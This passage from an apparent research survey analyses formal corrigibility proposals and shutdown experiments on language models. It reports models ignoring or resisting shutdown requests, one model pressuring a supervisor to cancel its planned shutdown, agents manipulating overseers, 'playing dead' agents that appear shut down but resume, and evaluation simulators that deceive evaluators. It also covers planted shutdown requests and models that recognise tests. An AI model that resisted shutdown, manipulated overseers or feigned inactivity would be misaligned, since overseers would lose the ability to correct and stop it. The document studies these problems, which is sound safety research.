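2. Before building the dangerous system, developers build and evaluate one whose scores lie between the two lists.
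3. That system escapes and presses the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Under the proof's conditions, the dangerous system can't exist, because the developers would have stopped before building it. Suppose a system that scores 8 for hacking and 6 for persuasion is dangerous, and scores of 4 and 3 are enough to escape. Developers who first try a system with scores of 6 and 5 get a warning, but those who jump from 3 and 2 straight to 8 and 6 don't. Conitzer offers the proof mainly to show how much has to go right. Commercial pressure makes the last condition especially doubtful, since a company whose system keeps shutting down may strengthen the inner sandbox instead of stopping.

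### Why shutdown-seeking agents are not corrigible

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) requires that agents neither prevent nor cause the pressing of the shutdown button. Shutdown-seeking agents violate the second condition by design. Goldstein and Robinson concede that their agents "may not be especially corrigible" for another reason. An agent whose only goal is shutdown may resist being given a different goal, because the new goal would make it less likely to shut down. Its developers could turn it off but might not be able to correct it while it was running.

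In Carey and Everitt's terms, obedience is easier to guarantee than caution, because the agent has no reason to ignore a shutdown request but may do damage to get one. Goldstein and Robinson accept this departure from corrigibility and present their proposal as an approach to safety that doesn't require corrigibility.

### Nayebi's five utilities

Nayebi starts from the off-switch game with private information and lets the agent send messages to the human. Five utilities score the agent's behaviour, in this order:

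1. *Deference*: +1 for waiting for the human's approval, and −1 for acting without it or turning itself off.
2. *Switch access*: 0 if the agent leaves the chance that the off switch works unchanged, and as low as −1 otherwise.
3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact*: 0 if it leaves the expected results on a set of other goals unchanged, and as low as −1 otherwise.
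5. *Task*: ordinary usefulness, between −B and B.

If the agent added these up, a good enough result on the task could make up for a violation. Suppose B = 10 and the agent can finish a job worth 10 by acting at once, which disables the switch and has an impact of −0.5. If it waits, the human will refuse permission and the task score will be 0. The agent tells the truth in both cases.

| Choice | Deference | Switch | Truth | Impact | Task | Sum with equal weights | Sum with large gaps |
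|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −1 | −1 | +1 | −0.5 | +10 | 8.5 | −135 |
| Wait | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 160 |

The agent acts with equal weights but waits under strict priority, because waiting scores higher on deference and the other columns then don't matter. It also waits with the weights 100, 80, 60, 50 and 1, shown in the last column.

Nayebi calls his utility lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum of this last kind. Writing the weights as α₁ to α₅, in decreasing order, he requires

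- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅, and
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c,

where c has to be the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero (0.5 in the example). These gaps protect deference only because the task score can't exceed B. If a job worth 400 came along, acting would score 255 and the agent would stop waiting. The strict ranking that Benavoli and colleagues propose would still hold. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) uses a compressing function to similar effect, so that forbidden actions always score below the best permitted one. It also describes designs that tolerate a specified loss on a higher objective, which keeps an agent from abandoning its task for a negligible gain in safety.

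Nayebi also makes a more general argument against using a single reward. He considers environments in which the agent earns nothing after switching off, some catastrophic states have positive rewards, and the agent can permanently replace its reward with a constant more than twice as large as anything it could otherwise earn. No single reward satisfies all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across these environments, because the agent always prefers to rewrite its reward. But splitting the reward into five parts doesn't by itself prevent tampering, since the proof would apply equally to the sum of Nayebi's five utilities if the agent could overwrite the total. His later theorems avoid this problem because they assume the utilities are fixed functions of what happens, which the agent has no way to rewrite.

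### The guarantee for a single decision

Nayebi's first theorem states that, if the agent has the exact utilities and the weights satisfy the three inequalities, every optimal policy waits, tells only the truth and has no measured impact. Subject to this, it does as well as possible on the task. To prove it, he takes an agent that sometimes acts without approval and makes it wait instead. This raises its score by at least

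Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

for each unit of probability moved. The corresponding margins for lying and impact are Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ and Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅. With the weights above, the three margins are 10, 50 and 5. All are positive, so the agent always gains by avoiding the violation.

In the earlier example about deleting files, Nayebi's agent would always wait and tell the user which code it has, because it picks the truthful message that is best for the task among those with equally low impact. This helps the user only if the task utility matches their interests. Otherwise, the agent will choose whichever truths are most likely to win approval for its own plan. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can omit crucial information.

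The printed definition of switch access is flawed because it counts as shutdown any state that follows when the agent waits and the human answers "off". The switch then works by definition, and the second utility is always 0, even if a broken wire leaves the agent running. The −1 in the table requires an independent definition of shutdown, such as Carey and Everitt's S=0.

Deference doesn't guarantee that the human benefits. In Nayebi's example, an agent waits for a human who approves everything. If the action is worth −2 and shutdown −1, the human gets −2. Like the indifference methods, the design provides only obedience, so Nayebi also assumes vigilance and caution and applies Carey and Everitt's theorem to show that the human benefits.

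A second theorem allows for mistakes. The chance that the agent fails to wait, lies or has a measurable impact is at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

Here ε_model is the largest error in the learned total score in any situation, and ε_ctrl is how far the agent's expected true score falls short of the best achievable. With ε_model = 0.01, ε_ctrl = 0.02 and the margins above, the limit is 0.06 × 0.32, or about 1.9%. These errors are tiny compared with the total score, which can reach 300. An error of 2 points, less than 1% of that maximum, raises the limit above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

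Nayebi's abstract describes the errors as mean-squared errors, but the theorem requires a limit on the worst error. A learned measure of deference could be accurate on average and still fail in the rare situations where the human wants to stop the agent.

### The guarantee over many decisions

The multi-step version repeats the game for T rounds and lets the agent create subagents, which must inherit the same five utilities. A reward counts for γ times as much with each round of delay. A violation now might bring rewards later, so the theorem requires each of the three margins to be larger than

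ε₀ = 2γB_max/(1−γ),

where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The chance of any failure during the T rounds is then at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1−γ)) × Σⱼ 1/(Δⱼ − ε₀) × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1)).

The condition on the margins requires γ to be below 1/10, so the agent has to care less than a tenth as much about the next round as about this one. This is because Δ₃ is always less than α₄, the smallest of the four safety weights, while B_max includes all four and must be more than 4.5 times α₄. Nayebi's appendix allows values of γ up to 1/3 in the best case, but that limit doesn't account for the fact that raising α₄ means raising the three larger weights too. For larger γ, he suggests clipping rewards, which means capping their size. But clipping every round to the same range also shrinks the margins, so the condition still fails when γ is 1/2 or more, and agents that make long-term plans need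 a γ much closer to 1.

The last factor in the formula also grows quickly. With γ = 1/10 and five rounds it is 11,111, and a smaller γ makes it larger. An agent this short-sighted gives little weight to the fifth round, so even a high chance of failure there barely lowers its total score. The theorem also limits the gradual loss of human control, measured from 0 to 1, but this limit is loose too. It allows a 96% chance that the loss exceeds 0.9 within ten rounds.

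The guarantee of benefit is weaker still. It holds only if the human's expected utility in every round without a failure is at least B, the highest possible value, and even then only if there is no error. The conditions are this strict because the proof allows for the possibility that shutting down at the start would have been worth B in every round. If shutdown is worth 0, as it is for the chatbot's user, the same argument works with some error, provided the human gains something in every round without a failure.

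### What a checker can establish

Someone might hack an agent and replace its utilities, so Nayebi asks whether a program could check if an altered agent will ever violate corrigibility. He proves that no program can do this for every agent and environment. For any computer program, one can build an agent that runs it and does nothing else unless the program finishes, then does something catastrophic. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent is safe could also tell whether any program eventually finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do.

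Despite this result, people can still prove that particular agents are safe. Developers can restrict themselves to designs they know how to analyse, and a checker can examine a limited number of steps. Nayebi argues that a checker can do this efficiently by running the agent repeatedly in simulation, with noise added to protect private data.

His proof covers less than the proposition states. The proposition concerns agents with no chance of a violation within the chosen number of steps, but the checker passes any agent for which it estimates that chance to be below 1/4. An agent that caused a catastrophe in 10% of runs would usually pass. The checker works if the agent and environment are deterministic, because the true chance is then either 0 or 1. Otherwise, more runs can give a tighter limit. About 3,000 runs without a violation would be good evidence that the chance is below one in a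 thousand. An agent that waits until after the last simulated step to commit a violation would still pass.

### Comparing the guarantees

| | Shutdown-seeking agent | Nayebi's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Promised behaviour | Switches itself off once it is capable enough | Waits for approval at every step |
| Main condition | Each dangerous capability provides an easier, harmless exit | The learned utilities are accurate in every situation |
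| Turning itself off | The goal | A violation |
| What people must do | Stop building stronger systems after a shutdown | Refuse approval when an action would be worse than shutdown |

The shutdown-seeking design is meant for an agent that has become more capable than its supervisors. It guarantees little about a weaker agent, which does tasks in exchange for being shut down and may act without permission if that helps. Nayebi's design covers both weak and strong agents, but only while the learned utilities remain accurate. A more capable agent may be better at finding situations where they are inaccurate. In those situations, the large weight on deference makes the agent sacrifice almost everything else to a mistaken measure of deference.

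Conitzer says designers can add the safety valve to other methods, but it doesn't combine easily with Nayebi's. If shutdown ranks above the five utilities, the agent will act without approval whenever this makes shutdown more likely. If it ranks below deference, an agent that can reach the off switch will wait for permission to use it instead of shutting down automatically.

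## From the causal model to a deployed system

The guarantees so far concern a causal model in which S is either 0 or 1, one person's request arrives as H, and the arrows show every influence. To apply them to a real system, a developer has to decide what S and H stand for and which arrows to draw. If any of these choices is wrong, a correct proof may not apply to the system. Even with the right model, the conditions will hold only approximately, so it also matters how quickly the guarantees weaken as the system departs from those conditions.

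### What counts as shutdown

Stopping a simple program's process shuts it down. Carey and Everitt point out that switching off a more advanced system directly may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, or ineffective if it has outsourced its work to other agents. They suggest that the agent should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

These two aims can conflict. The agent running the electricity network can stop at once, or it can keep running the network for an hour while it transfers control to human operators. In the earlier example, S=0 meant an abrupt stop worth −10 to the customers, so the agent wasn't cautious and a vigilant human had no reason to ask for shutdown. If S=0 instead means a completed handover worth 0, the same agent is cautious and a vigilant human must ask for shutdown, because letting the agent carry on is still worth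 −3.

Defining shutdown as a handover is better for the customers but makes obedience harder to check, because the agent has to do skilled work after being told to stop. An agent that never quite finishes the handover looks much like a careful one. A deadline would help. Gunter and colleagues model shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent can't leave, and let the designer choose which states qualify. For example, the designer could count only shutdowns within five minutes of deployment, or only those where the agent left no remote subagents running. They concede that detecting subagents may be difficult in practice.

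Copies raise a similar problem. A language model usually runs as many separate sessions, so when a user tells one of them to stop, S=0 could mean that

- this session has ended,
- this session and everything it started have ended, or
- no copy of the model is running anywhere.

The narrowest reading of a shutdown request ignores background jobs that the session launched, and the broadest lets one user switch off everyone else's assistant. Carey and Everitt's definition, which covers the agent and any subagents, fits the middle reading. It is still unclear what counts as a subagent when the agent has passed work to another company's system or hired a person. An agent can cancel a process it started, but it can't unsend an email. A strict reading of obedience forbids the agent from giving work to anyone who might continue after a shutdown request, while a loose one lets it keep a project going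 through other people. Designers could allow the agent to delegate only work that it can cancel or that its overseers have agreed may continue.

### Whose request counts

In the model, H is the human's request, but a deployed agent receives messages that may come from its user, the user's employer, the developer or an attacker. In the main *ShutdownMod* tests, Biyani and colleagues let agents check a digital signature to find out whether a shutdown request came from the trusted operator. They also ran tests without this check, where the request arrived as plain text. In a third set, they planted shutdown requests in files and database results that the agent read during its task, so the correct response was to carry on. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

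| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

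When the models couldn't check where a request came from, those that usually obeyed plain-text requests to stop also tended to obey planted ones, while Qwen and Fable 5 often ignored both. Each model faced only 32 planted requests, so small differences in the last column mean little.

An agent that stops when an attacker tells it to can still count as obedient. To be obedient, an agent that can't tell genuine requests from forged ones must stop for both, so anyone who can write to its files can switch it off. A signature check solves this problem in principle, but some agents carried on even after the check had confirmed the request. In the tests built from real developers' sessions, 60.8% of non-compliant responses followed a successful check.

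Several people may also have the authority to stop an agent. Suppose two overseers each notice a needed shutdown 90% of the time, and an attacker has a 1% chance of impersonating each of them, with all of these chances independent. If one request is enough, 99% of needed shutdowns go ahead, but the attacker can stop the agent about 2% of the time. If both overseers must ask, the attacker's chance falls to 0.01%, but only 81% of needed shutdowns go ahead. Whoever defines H has to settle this trade-off before anyone can assess vigilance.

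Carey and Everitt accept that some users will make harmful requests and that designers will have to limit those users' control. Obedience allows this because it covers only requests to stop, so an agent can refuse to write malware and still shut down when told. Requests to stop are harder to handle when stopping would itself cause harm, such as an order to shut down a hospital's monitoring system during an emergency. Caution limits only the average harm from shutdown, so it doesn't limit the harm from a particular order like this one.

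The guarantee of benefit also applies only to the person whose utility is U. If the human in the model is a fraudster, a shutdown instructable agent benefits the fraudster, whatever happens to the victims. Carey and Everitt think control through a democratic process would be better, although they note it could still produce inappropriate requests.

### Who draws the causal graph

For now, developers draw the graph, and a single missing arrow can reverse the conclusion about a policy. Suppose the developer doesn't realise that the chatbot can manipulate people, and so leaves out the arrow from manipulation (M) to the request (H). In the developer's model, users ask for shutdown exactly when the conversation is bad for them, whatever the chatbot does. The manipulate-and-obey policy then appears to meet all three conditions and to give users +1/2 on average, when it actually gives them −1/2.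 The proof is still valid, but it relies on the false assumption that users can't be manipulated.

Omitting an arrow from the causal graph does more damage than including an unnecessary one. A missing arrow can hide a real instrumental control incentive, so that the graphical test clears an agent that has one. An unnecessary arrow can make the test indicate an incentive that doesn't exist, and the developer then has to examine the functions more closely. This is a reason to include doubtful arrows, although the test can't rule out any incentives if everything in the graph affects everything else.

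A capable agent might learn the correct graph itself. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that performs optimally under every change to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for this result, including that the agent's decision affects its utility only directly. A shutdown problem doesn't meet this condition, because the agent's first decision affects the outcome through the request and the shutdown. The paper cites a partial extension of the result to indirect effects. Even if the agent did learn the right graph, the developers would still need to extract it from the agent.

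### How much error the benefit proof tolerates

Shutdown instructability requires vigilance with probability 1. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this is strict, and they leave the question of when something close to vigilance is safe enough to future work. A small change to their benefit proof gives a partial answer.

Let W be the most the human can lose in any run compared with shutting the agent down. A shutdown is *needed* when vigilance would require the human to ask for it. Let f be the chance that a shutdown is needed in a run but doesn't happen.

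The original proof still applies wherever shutdown isn't needed or does happen. Where a needed shutdown fails, the human gets at most W less than under shutdown. Averaging over all runs gives

E[U] ≥ E[U₀] − fW.

If the agent is cautious, E[U₀] is at least 0, so the human's expected utility is at least −fW. With a failure chance f of 1 in 10,000 and a largest loss W of 1,000,000, this lower bound is −100. It can't be raised without further assumptions, because if one run in 10,000 loses 1,000,000 and every other outcome is worth 0, the average is exactly −100.

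A shutdown can fail because nobody asks for it or because the agent ignores the request. Suppose one run in 100 needs a shutdown, the overseers miss 5% of these cases, and the agent ignores 1% of the requests it receives. Then f = 0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 6 in 10,000, and the limit on the loss is 595. Making the agent perfectly obedient would lower the limit only to 500, because most failures come from overseers missing cases.

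Developers can compensate for unreliable shutdown by limiting the harm the agent can do. If the agent can reduce people's utility by at most 1,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance that shutdown fails lowers the guaranteed utility by only 0.1. Alternatively, if shutdown leaves people with a utility of at least +100, they are still guaranteed to benefit in the original example.

Showing that failures are this rare is difficult. Testers need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Biyani and colleagues ran 9,000 tests on each model. If those tests were independent, a perfect score would support a limit of about 1 in 3,000 on how often the model ignores requests. The actual limit would be weaker because the tests reused 150 tasks and sessions. A perfect score would also provide no evidence about how often the overseers fail to make requests.

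### When the environment changes

Test results are also less informative if the agent behaves differently in use. Gunter and colleagues study whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one environment will still not resist it in a similar one. They model the environment as a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state, and the agent collects rewards.

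Their first theorem concerns highly capable agents with a known reward function. Suppose every policy within ε of the best achievable reward reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best then reaches one in at most N+1 steps on average. Two environments are similar if their states offer similar rewards and lead to states that are themselves similar in the same sense.

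The theorem also requires the safe states in the new environment to be clearly different from all the others. Gunter and colleagues show what can happen otherwise in an example they call "playing dead". They replace every route to shutdown with a route to a new state that looks almost the same but gives the agent a small probability of becoming active again at each step. By their measure the environment has barely changed, yet no near-optimal policy ever reaches a safe state. If that probability is 0.001, an inspector who watches the agent for 100 steps has less than a 10% chance of seeing it become active again.

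Gunter and colleagues describe this as deceptive behaviour and compare it to digital organisms that played dead in evolution experiments. But the agent can no longer really shut down in their altered environment, so the example is at least as much about a faulty off switch. Either way, an agent's inactivity isn't good evidence that it has shut down unless someone has checked that it can't resume.

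Their second theorem covers fixed policies that respond smoothly to small changes in their input, as language models do. It limits how much a small change to the environment can lower the probability of eventual shutdown. For each unit of change, the probability falls by less than

n(1 + 1/(1−λ))/(1−λ),

where n is the number of safe states and λ measures how slowly the agent leaves the states from which it can still reach shutdown. If the agent has a 1% chance of shutting down at each step, λ is 0.99. With one safe state, the limit is then 100 × 101 = 10,100. A total change of one in a million in the transition probabilities could therefore lower the chance of shutdown by about 1 percentage point. The theorem applies only to sufficiently small changes, which Gunter and colleagues admit may be too small to be of practical use.

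They expect the problem to get worse as models improve. A more capable model is better at distinguishing tests from real use, so its internal representations of the two will be further apart, and the theorem will allow a larger fall in safety. Developers can at least measure the distance between the representations directly.

Both theorems concern only whether the agent shuts down eventually, so it could first resist for a long time or do a great deal of harm. Gunter and colleagues point out that adding a tiny chance of shutdown to every step would make any agent count as safe by their first definition. They also note that their conditions include neither obedience nor vigilance, and suggest extending the work to shutdown instructability. Their theorems therefore don't show that an agent which obeys requests in tests will obey them in a slightly different environment.

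### Vigilance when people can't follow the work

Vigilance is especially difficult for people who can't follow what the agent is doing. Carey and Everitt suggest that developers could help by training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, having AI advisers debate those plans, or detecting lies with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings.

Friedl and colleagues identify a limit to the first remedy. They study *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of training an agent to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. They call an answer honest if the agent considers it the most probable one. Developers who can't see the agent's beliefs might instead reward answers that an evaluator judges true, and hope that this makes the agent honest.

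In one of their examples, an agent learns to predict whether pieces of code are correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. Even if every label is right, two rules fit the training data. An honest agent reports whether it thinks the code is correct, while an *evaluation simulator* reports whether the engineer would think so. They give the same answers in training but disagree about code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

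Their impossibility theorem states that training may produce the simulator instead of an honest agent if

- the rewards follow the evaluator's best guess,
- the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and
- the training method doesn't favour any one of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others.

The theorem doesn't give the probability of this outcome. A related theorem has a stronger conclusion: if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent is a simulator. This result also needs the extra conditions from Richens and Everitt's work. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Otherwise, it may be hard even to define an honest answer.

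These results don't rule out selecting an honest agent by examining its internals, and Friedl and colleagues recommend research on interpretability.

An example with invented numbers illustrates what this means for vigilance. In it, an agent reports whether each of its plans is safe.

| Plan | Share of plans | Simulator's report | Utility if the agent continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | Safe | +1 |
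| Harm that people can see | 5% | Harmful | −100 |
| Harm that people can't see | 5% | Safe | −100 |

Shutdown is worth 0. With an honest agent, people stop all the harmful plans and average +0.9. With a simulator, people who trust its reports average 0.9 − 5 = −4.1. They aren't vigilant, because continuing after a report of "safe" is worth about −4.3 on average. A vigilant person would ask for shutdown whatever the simulator reported, and would get 0. So people can be vigilant with an agent they can't understand, but they may have to give up everything useful it does. They would also need to know roughly how common hidden harm is, which is hard to estimate because the harm is hidden.

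People may also learn too late what an agent did, even if the action is easy to understand. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files, and the company learned of it in August. Until then, nobody at the company could have responded to the action by asking the agent to stop, so an obedient agent would not have helped. These dates don't show whether the agent would have obeyed a request or whether it concealed anything. They also don't show whether vigilance failed, because that depends on whether running the agent was worse on average than stopping it, given what the staff knew.

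A shutdown request in August could not have undone the access in June. In Carey and Everitt's model, harm that has already happened lowers the value of continuing and the value of shutdown equally, so it does not affect the comparison that defines vigilance. It still affects caution, but only as part of an average.

### What experiments on language models measure

Most shutdown experiments test whether a model obeys a shutdown request. In their experiment with maths problems, Schlatter and colleagues imposed the request themselves, much as the intervention do(H=0) would. Thorstad reports that instructing the three most capable models to comply lowered resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Clarifying that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its task reduced its resistance to 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over every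 other instruction reduced it to 2%.

In their reanalysis at Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used a stricter measure that counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 7% of 1,000 runs with the original instructions and in 84% when they warned it in advance to allow shutdown. When they made clear that shutdown took precedence and explained how to comply, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all complied every time. Compliance stayed at 100% when they added that a newer model would replace the one being shut down.

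Obedience in these experiments therefore depended on both the model and its instructions. A few sentences in the instructions changed the compliance rate from 7% to 100%, so a test with one set of instructions is weak evidence of how a model will behave when deployed with another. Thorstad also cautions against drawing broad conclusions from a single task that involved no serious harm, especially since most of the persistent resistance came from one model.

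*ShutdownMod* covers more situations, and its results vary with the wording of the request too. In the real developers' sessions, 2.7% of responses to a direct request to stop were non-compliant, compared with 0.3% when the request explained that someone had cancelled the task. Qwen's rate for direct requests was 18.2%. On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant models carried on working, so a monitor that detected only explicit refusals or requests for delay would have missed them.

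Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.95 for one benchmark and 0.98 for the other. For the tests built from real sessions it was 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of actual use. This makes the tests from real sessions more convincing, although it doesn't show whether the tested models recognised a test.

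Few experiments allow a model to influence whether anyone asks it to stop. Thorstad describes one by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and it pressured the supervisor to cancel the plan. Cullen and colleagues' questions about influencing an overseer also concern whether the model is asked to stop, but the models only chose between written answers.

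| Experiment | What the researchers observed | Closest part of the formal model |
|---|---|---|
| Schlatter and colleagues | Whether the model kept working after the warning | Obedience, including whether shutdown took effect |
| Rajamanoharan and Nanda | Whether it complied immediately | The agent's decision after the request (D₂) |
| Biyani and colleagues | Whether it chose to stop when an inserted request arrived | The agent's decision after the request (D₂) |
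| Lynch and colleagues | Whether it tried to prevent a planned shutdown | Influence on the request (H) |
| Cullen and colleagues | Whether it chose to influence an overseer in written questions | Influence on the request (H) |

The obedience rates apply only to the requests and situations the researchers tested. Biyani and colleagues also point out that a model's decision to stop doesn't establish that its process has shut down for good. Their models were pursuing tasks the researchers had set, so the results don't show how a model would respond if it had acquired a harmful goal of its own in training.

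None of these experiments measures vigilance. An agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would count as fully compliant in *ShutdownMod*, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge. They propose letting agents influence whether and when the request arrives. Measuring vigilance would also require human overseers and tasks where researchers already know which runs should stop.

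Caution would be easier to test, at least for programming. Researchers could interrupt an agent halfway through changing a database and compare the database with its state before the agent began. *ShutdownMod* already interrupts tasks at many points, but its benchmark replays recorded histories without executing any commands, so it can't show what an interruption would break.

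## Whether corrigibility is simpler to define than alignment

To measure vigilance, researchers need to know which runs people ought to stop, and that depends on what is good for those people. But corrigibility was appealing because designers could pursue it without writing down everything that is good for people. Whether it saves them that work depends on the definition they choose and on what "simpler" means.

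### Three senses of "simpler"

One definition can be simpler than another because it is shorter, because it requires less information about human values, or because developers can more easily train an agent to meet it and check that it does.

A fair comparison has to count what goes into each definition, not just its length. Full alignment has one of the shortest definitions: choose the policy with the highest E[U], where U is the human's utility. All the difficulty is in specifying U. The definition of obedience is about as short, and the hard part is defining "shutdown". The table lists what designers need in order to state each definition or apply each method, apart from the agent's task and a general model of its environment. It leaves out the further assumptions used in the proofs of benefit.

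| Definition or method | Human's utility | How the human behaves | Concept of shutdown | Run length | Truthfulness or low impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full alignment | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Shutdown instructability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown alignment | Yes | Only what they know | Yes | No | No |
| Non-obstruction | Yes, in several versions | Yes, in several versions | Yes | No | No |
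| Learning from the human | The agent infers it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Obedience alone | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Utility indifference | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Causal indifference | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Neutrality about run length | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shutdown-seeking | No | To design its surroundings | Yes | No | No |
| Nayebi's five utilities | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

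The last six rows don't require the human's utility, so in the second sense they are simpler than alignment. They still involve some value judgements, because someone has to decide whose requests count. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as partly a normative question of governance. It also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. The formula for obedience doesn't make this distinction.

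The ranking changes if we compare how easy the definitions are to check. Testers can check obedience by issuing requests, and neutrality by recording how often an agent chooses each run length. Indifference is harder to check, because an agent may leave people alone for some other reason. A shutdown-seeking agent's goal is very short to state, but its designers must make sure that every dangerous capability gives it a harmless way to switch off. The definitions that include U require someone to judge case by case whether shutdown would have been better. An agent that learns from the human needs a correct account of how that person makes mistakes.

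Nayebi's scheme is the longest, with five utilities and three inequalities, but he suggests a way to measure each utility in today's language models. He would measure deference by the probability the model assigns to ending its output, and truthfulness by checking the model's statements against retrieved documents. He expects measures of truthfulness and impact to need richer data before they work for agents that use tools for hours. The measure of deference is also much cruder than the concept, since a model can end its output while a program it launched keeps running.

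### The utility function inside the constraints

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm, *constrained optimisation*, that turns their definition directly into a design:

1. For every policy, calculate the probability that the human is vigilant, the probability that shutdown follows do(H=0), and E[U₀], the human's expected utility under shutdown.
2. Discard every policy for which either probability is below 1 or E[U₀] is negative.
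3. From the remaining policies, choose the one with the highest expected task reward.

If any policy remains after the second step, the policy the algorithm chooses is shutdown instructable by definition. Suppose the chatbot gets a reward of 1 when the conversation continues and 0 when it stops. Ignoring every request would get the most reward, but that policy isn't obedient. The only policies left are "respect and obey", with an average reward of 1/2, and always shutting down, with a reward of 0. The algorithm chooses "respect and obey", which gives the user an expected utility of +1/2.

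The first step is difficult because the conditions for vigilance and caution both contain the human's true utility function, which is why Carey and Everitt call them *value-laden*. To find out which policies keep the user vigilant, the designers had to know that U = S(2L−1). They could then have told the chatbot to maximise U, and the user would also have got +1/2. That would make instruction unnecessary, or at least much less useful. Instruction would still have one advantage, which Carey and Everitt mention in a footnote. A chatbot that maximised U might choose manipulate and invert, which also gives the user +1/2, and then obstruct a user who changed their mind.

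Carey and Everitt add that a corrigible system was supposed to help its operators even if its utility function contained errors. The algorithm can fail badly at this in the chatbot example. Suppose the designers wrongly believe that every conversation is good for the user, and flattery that manipulates the user earns the chatbot a small bonus. By their calculations, nobody needs to stop a conversation, so every policy passes the vigilance test. Among the obedient policies, "manipulate and obey" now earns the most, so the algorithm chooses it. The user's actual expected utility is −1/2. The designers' mistake about the user's utility disabled the constraint that was meant to protect the user.

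The designers could keep only the obedience constraint, since it isn't value-laden. With the same bonus for flattery, the algorithm would again choose to manipulate and obey, and the user would again get −1/2. The value-free part of the definition therefore can't ensure on its own that the user benefits.

### Aiming at a condition that nobody can calculate

Carey and Everitt reply that their definition can serve as a target for methods that don't need full knowledge of U. For vigilance, they suggest debates between AI advisers, along with the other aids to supervision described earlier. For caution, they suggest *impact penalties*, which favour actions with small or reversible effects.

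For the agent that makes itself indispensable to an electricity network, an impact penalty might track three auxiliary goals, one of which is that customers would still have power if the agent stopped. Taking over the network lowers the score for this goal from 1 to 0. If the other two scores don't change, the average change is 1/3, and the penalty is proportional to that average. The designers don't have to specify how bad a blackout would be.

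This avoids most, but not all, of the value problem. If none of the auxiliary goals concerned the power supply, the takeover would have no measured impact. A penalty on all change also discourages improvements. If the agent installed a backup system that raised the first score from 0.7 to 1, it would be penalized for an average change of 0.1.

The reply is most convincing for research. In a simulation, researchers choose the user's utility, so they can calculate exactly whether debate or an impact penalty achieves vigilance and caution. They can then use the definition to compare methods, and the circularity does no harm. But the methods still have to work for real people, whose utility nobody has written down, and Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short.

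The conditions also don't require all of U to be specified. Vigilance depends only on whether continuing is worse than shutdown. In the earlier example, the agent provides a cure worth +10 while manipulating people. If the designers don't know whether the manipulation is worth −4 or −9, continuing is worth either +6 or +1, which is better than shutdown in both cases. An agent that maximised U might also have to compare this plan with a slower treatment worth +5 that involves no manipulation, and that choice depends on which figure is correct. The advantage is smaller when outcomes are uncertain, because the comparison with shutdown then also depends on how much better or worse each outcome is than shutdown.

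Thorstad's version of the problem is even less demanding, requiring an agent to accept shutdown only when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. People who disagree about most questions of value could agree on many such cases, but the requirement wouldn't protect the chatbot's users.

Nayebi criticises Carey and Everitt for assuming access to an explicit human utility, U, and presents his own scheme as an "amoral" target. He also cites his earlier work, which found inherent barriers to alignment when there are too many objectives, even for agents with unlimited computing power. This favours a small set of safety values. But his proof that people benefit still assumes vigilance and caution, so it still depends on U, through an assumption about the overseer instead of an input from the designer. That is a real gain if people can recognise when they want a machine to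 stop without being able to write down why.

### Arguments that corrigibility is an easier target

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that corrigibility is a broad target, and that an agent which starts close to it will tend to move closer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have preferences about how an agent treats them. They want it to inform them, leave them in control and let them correct it.
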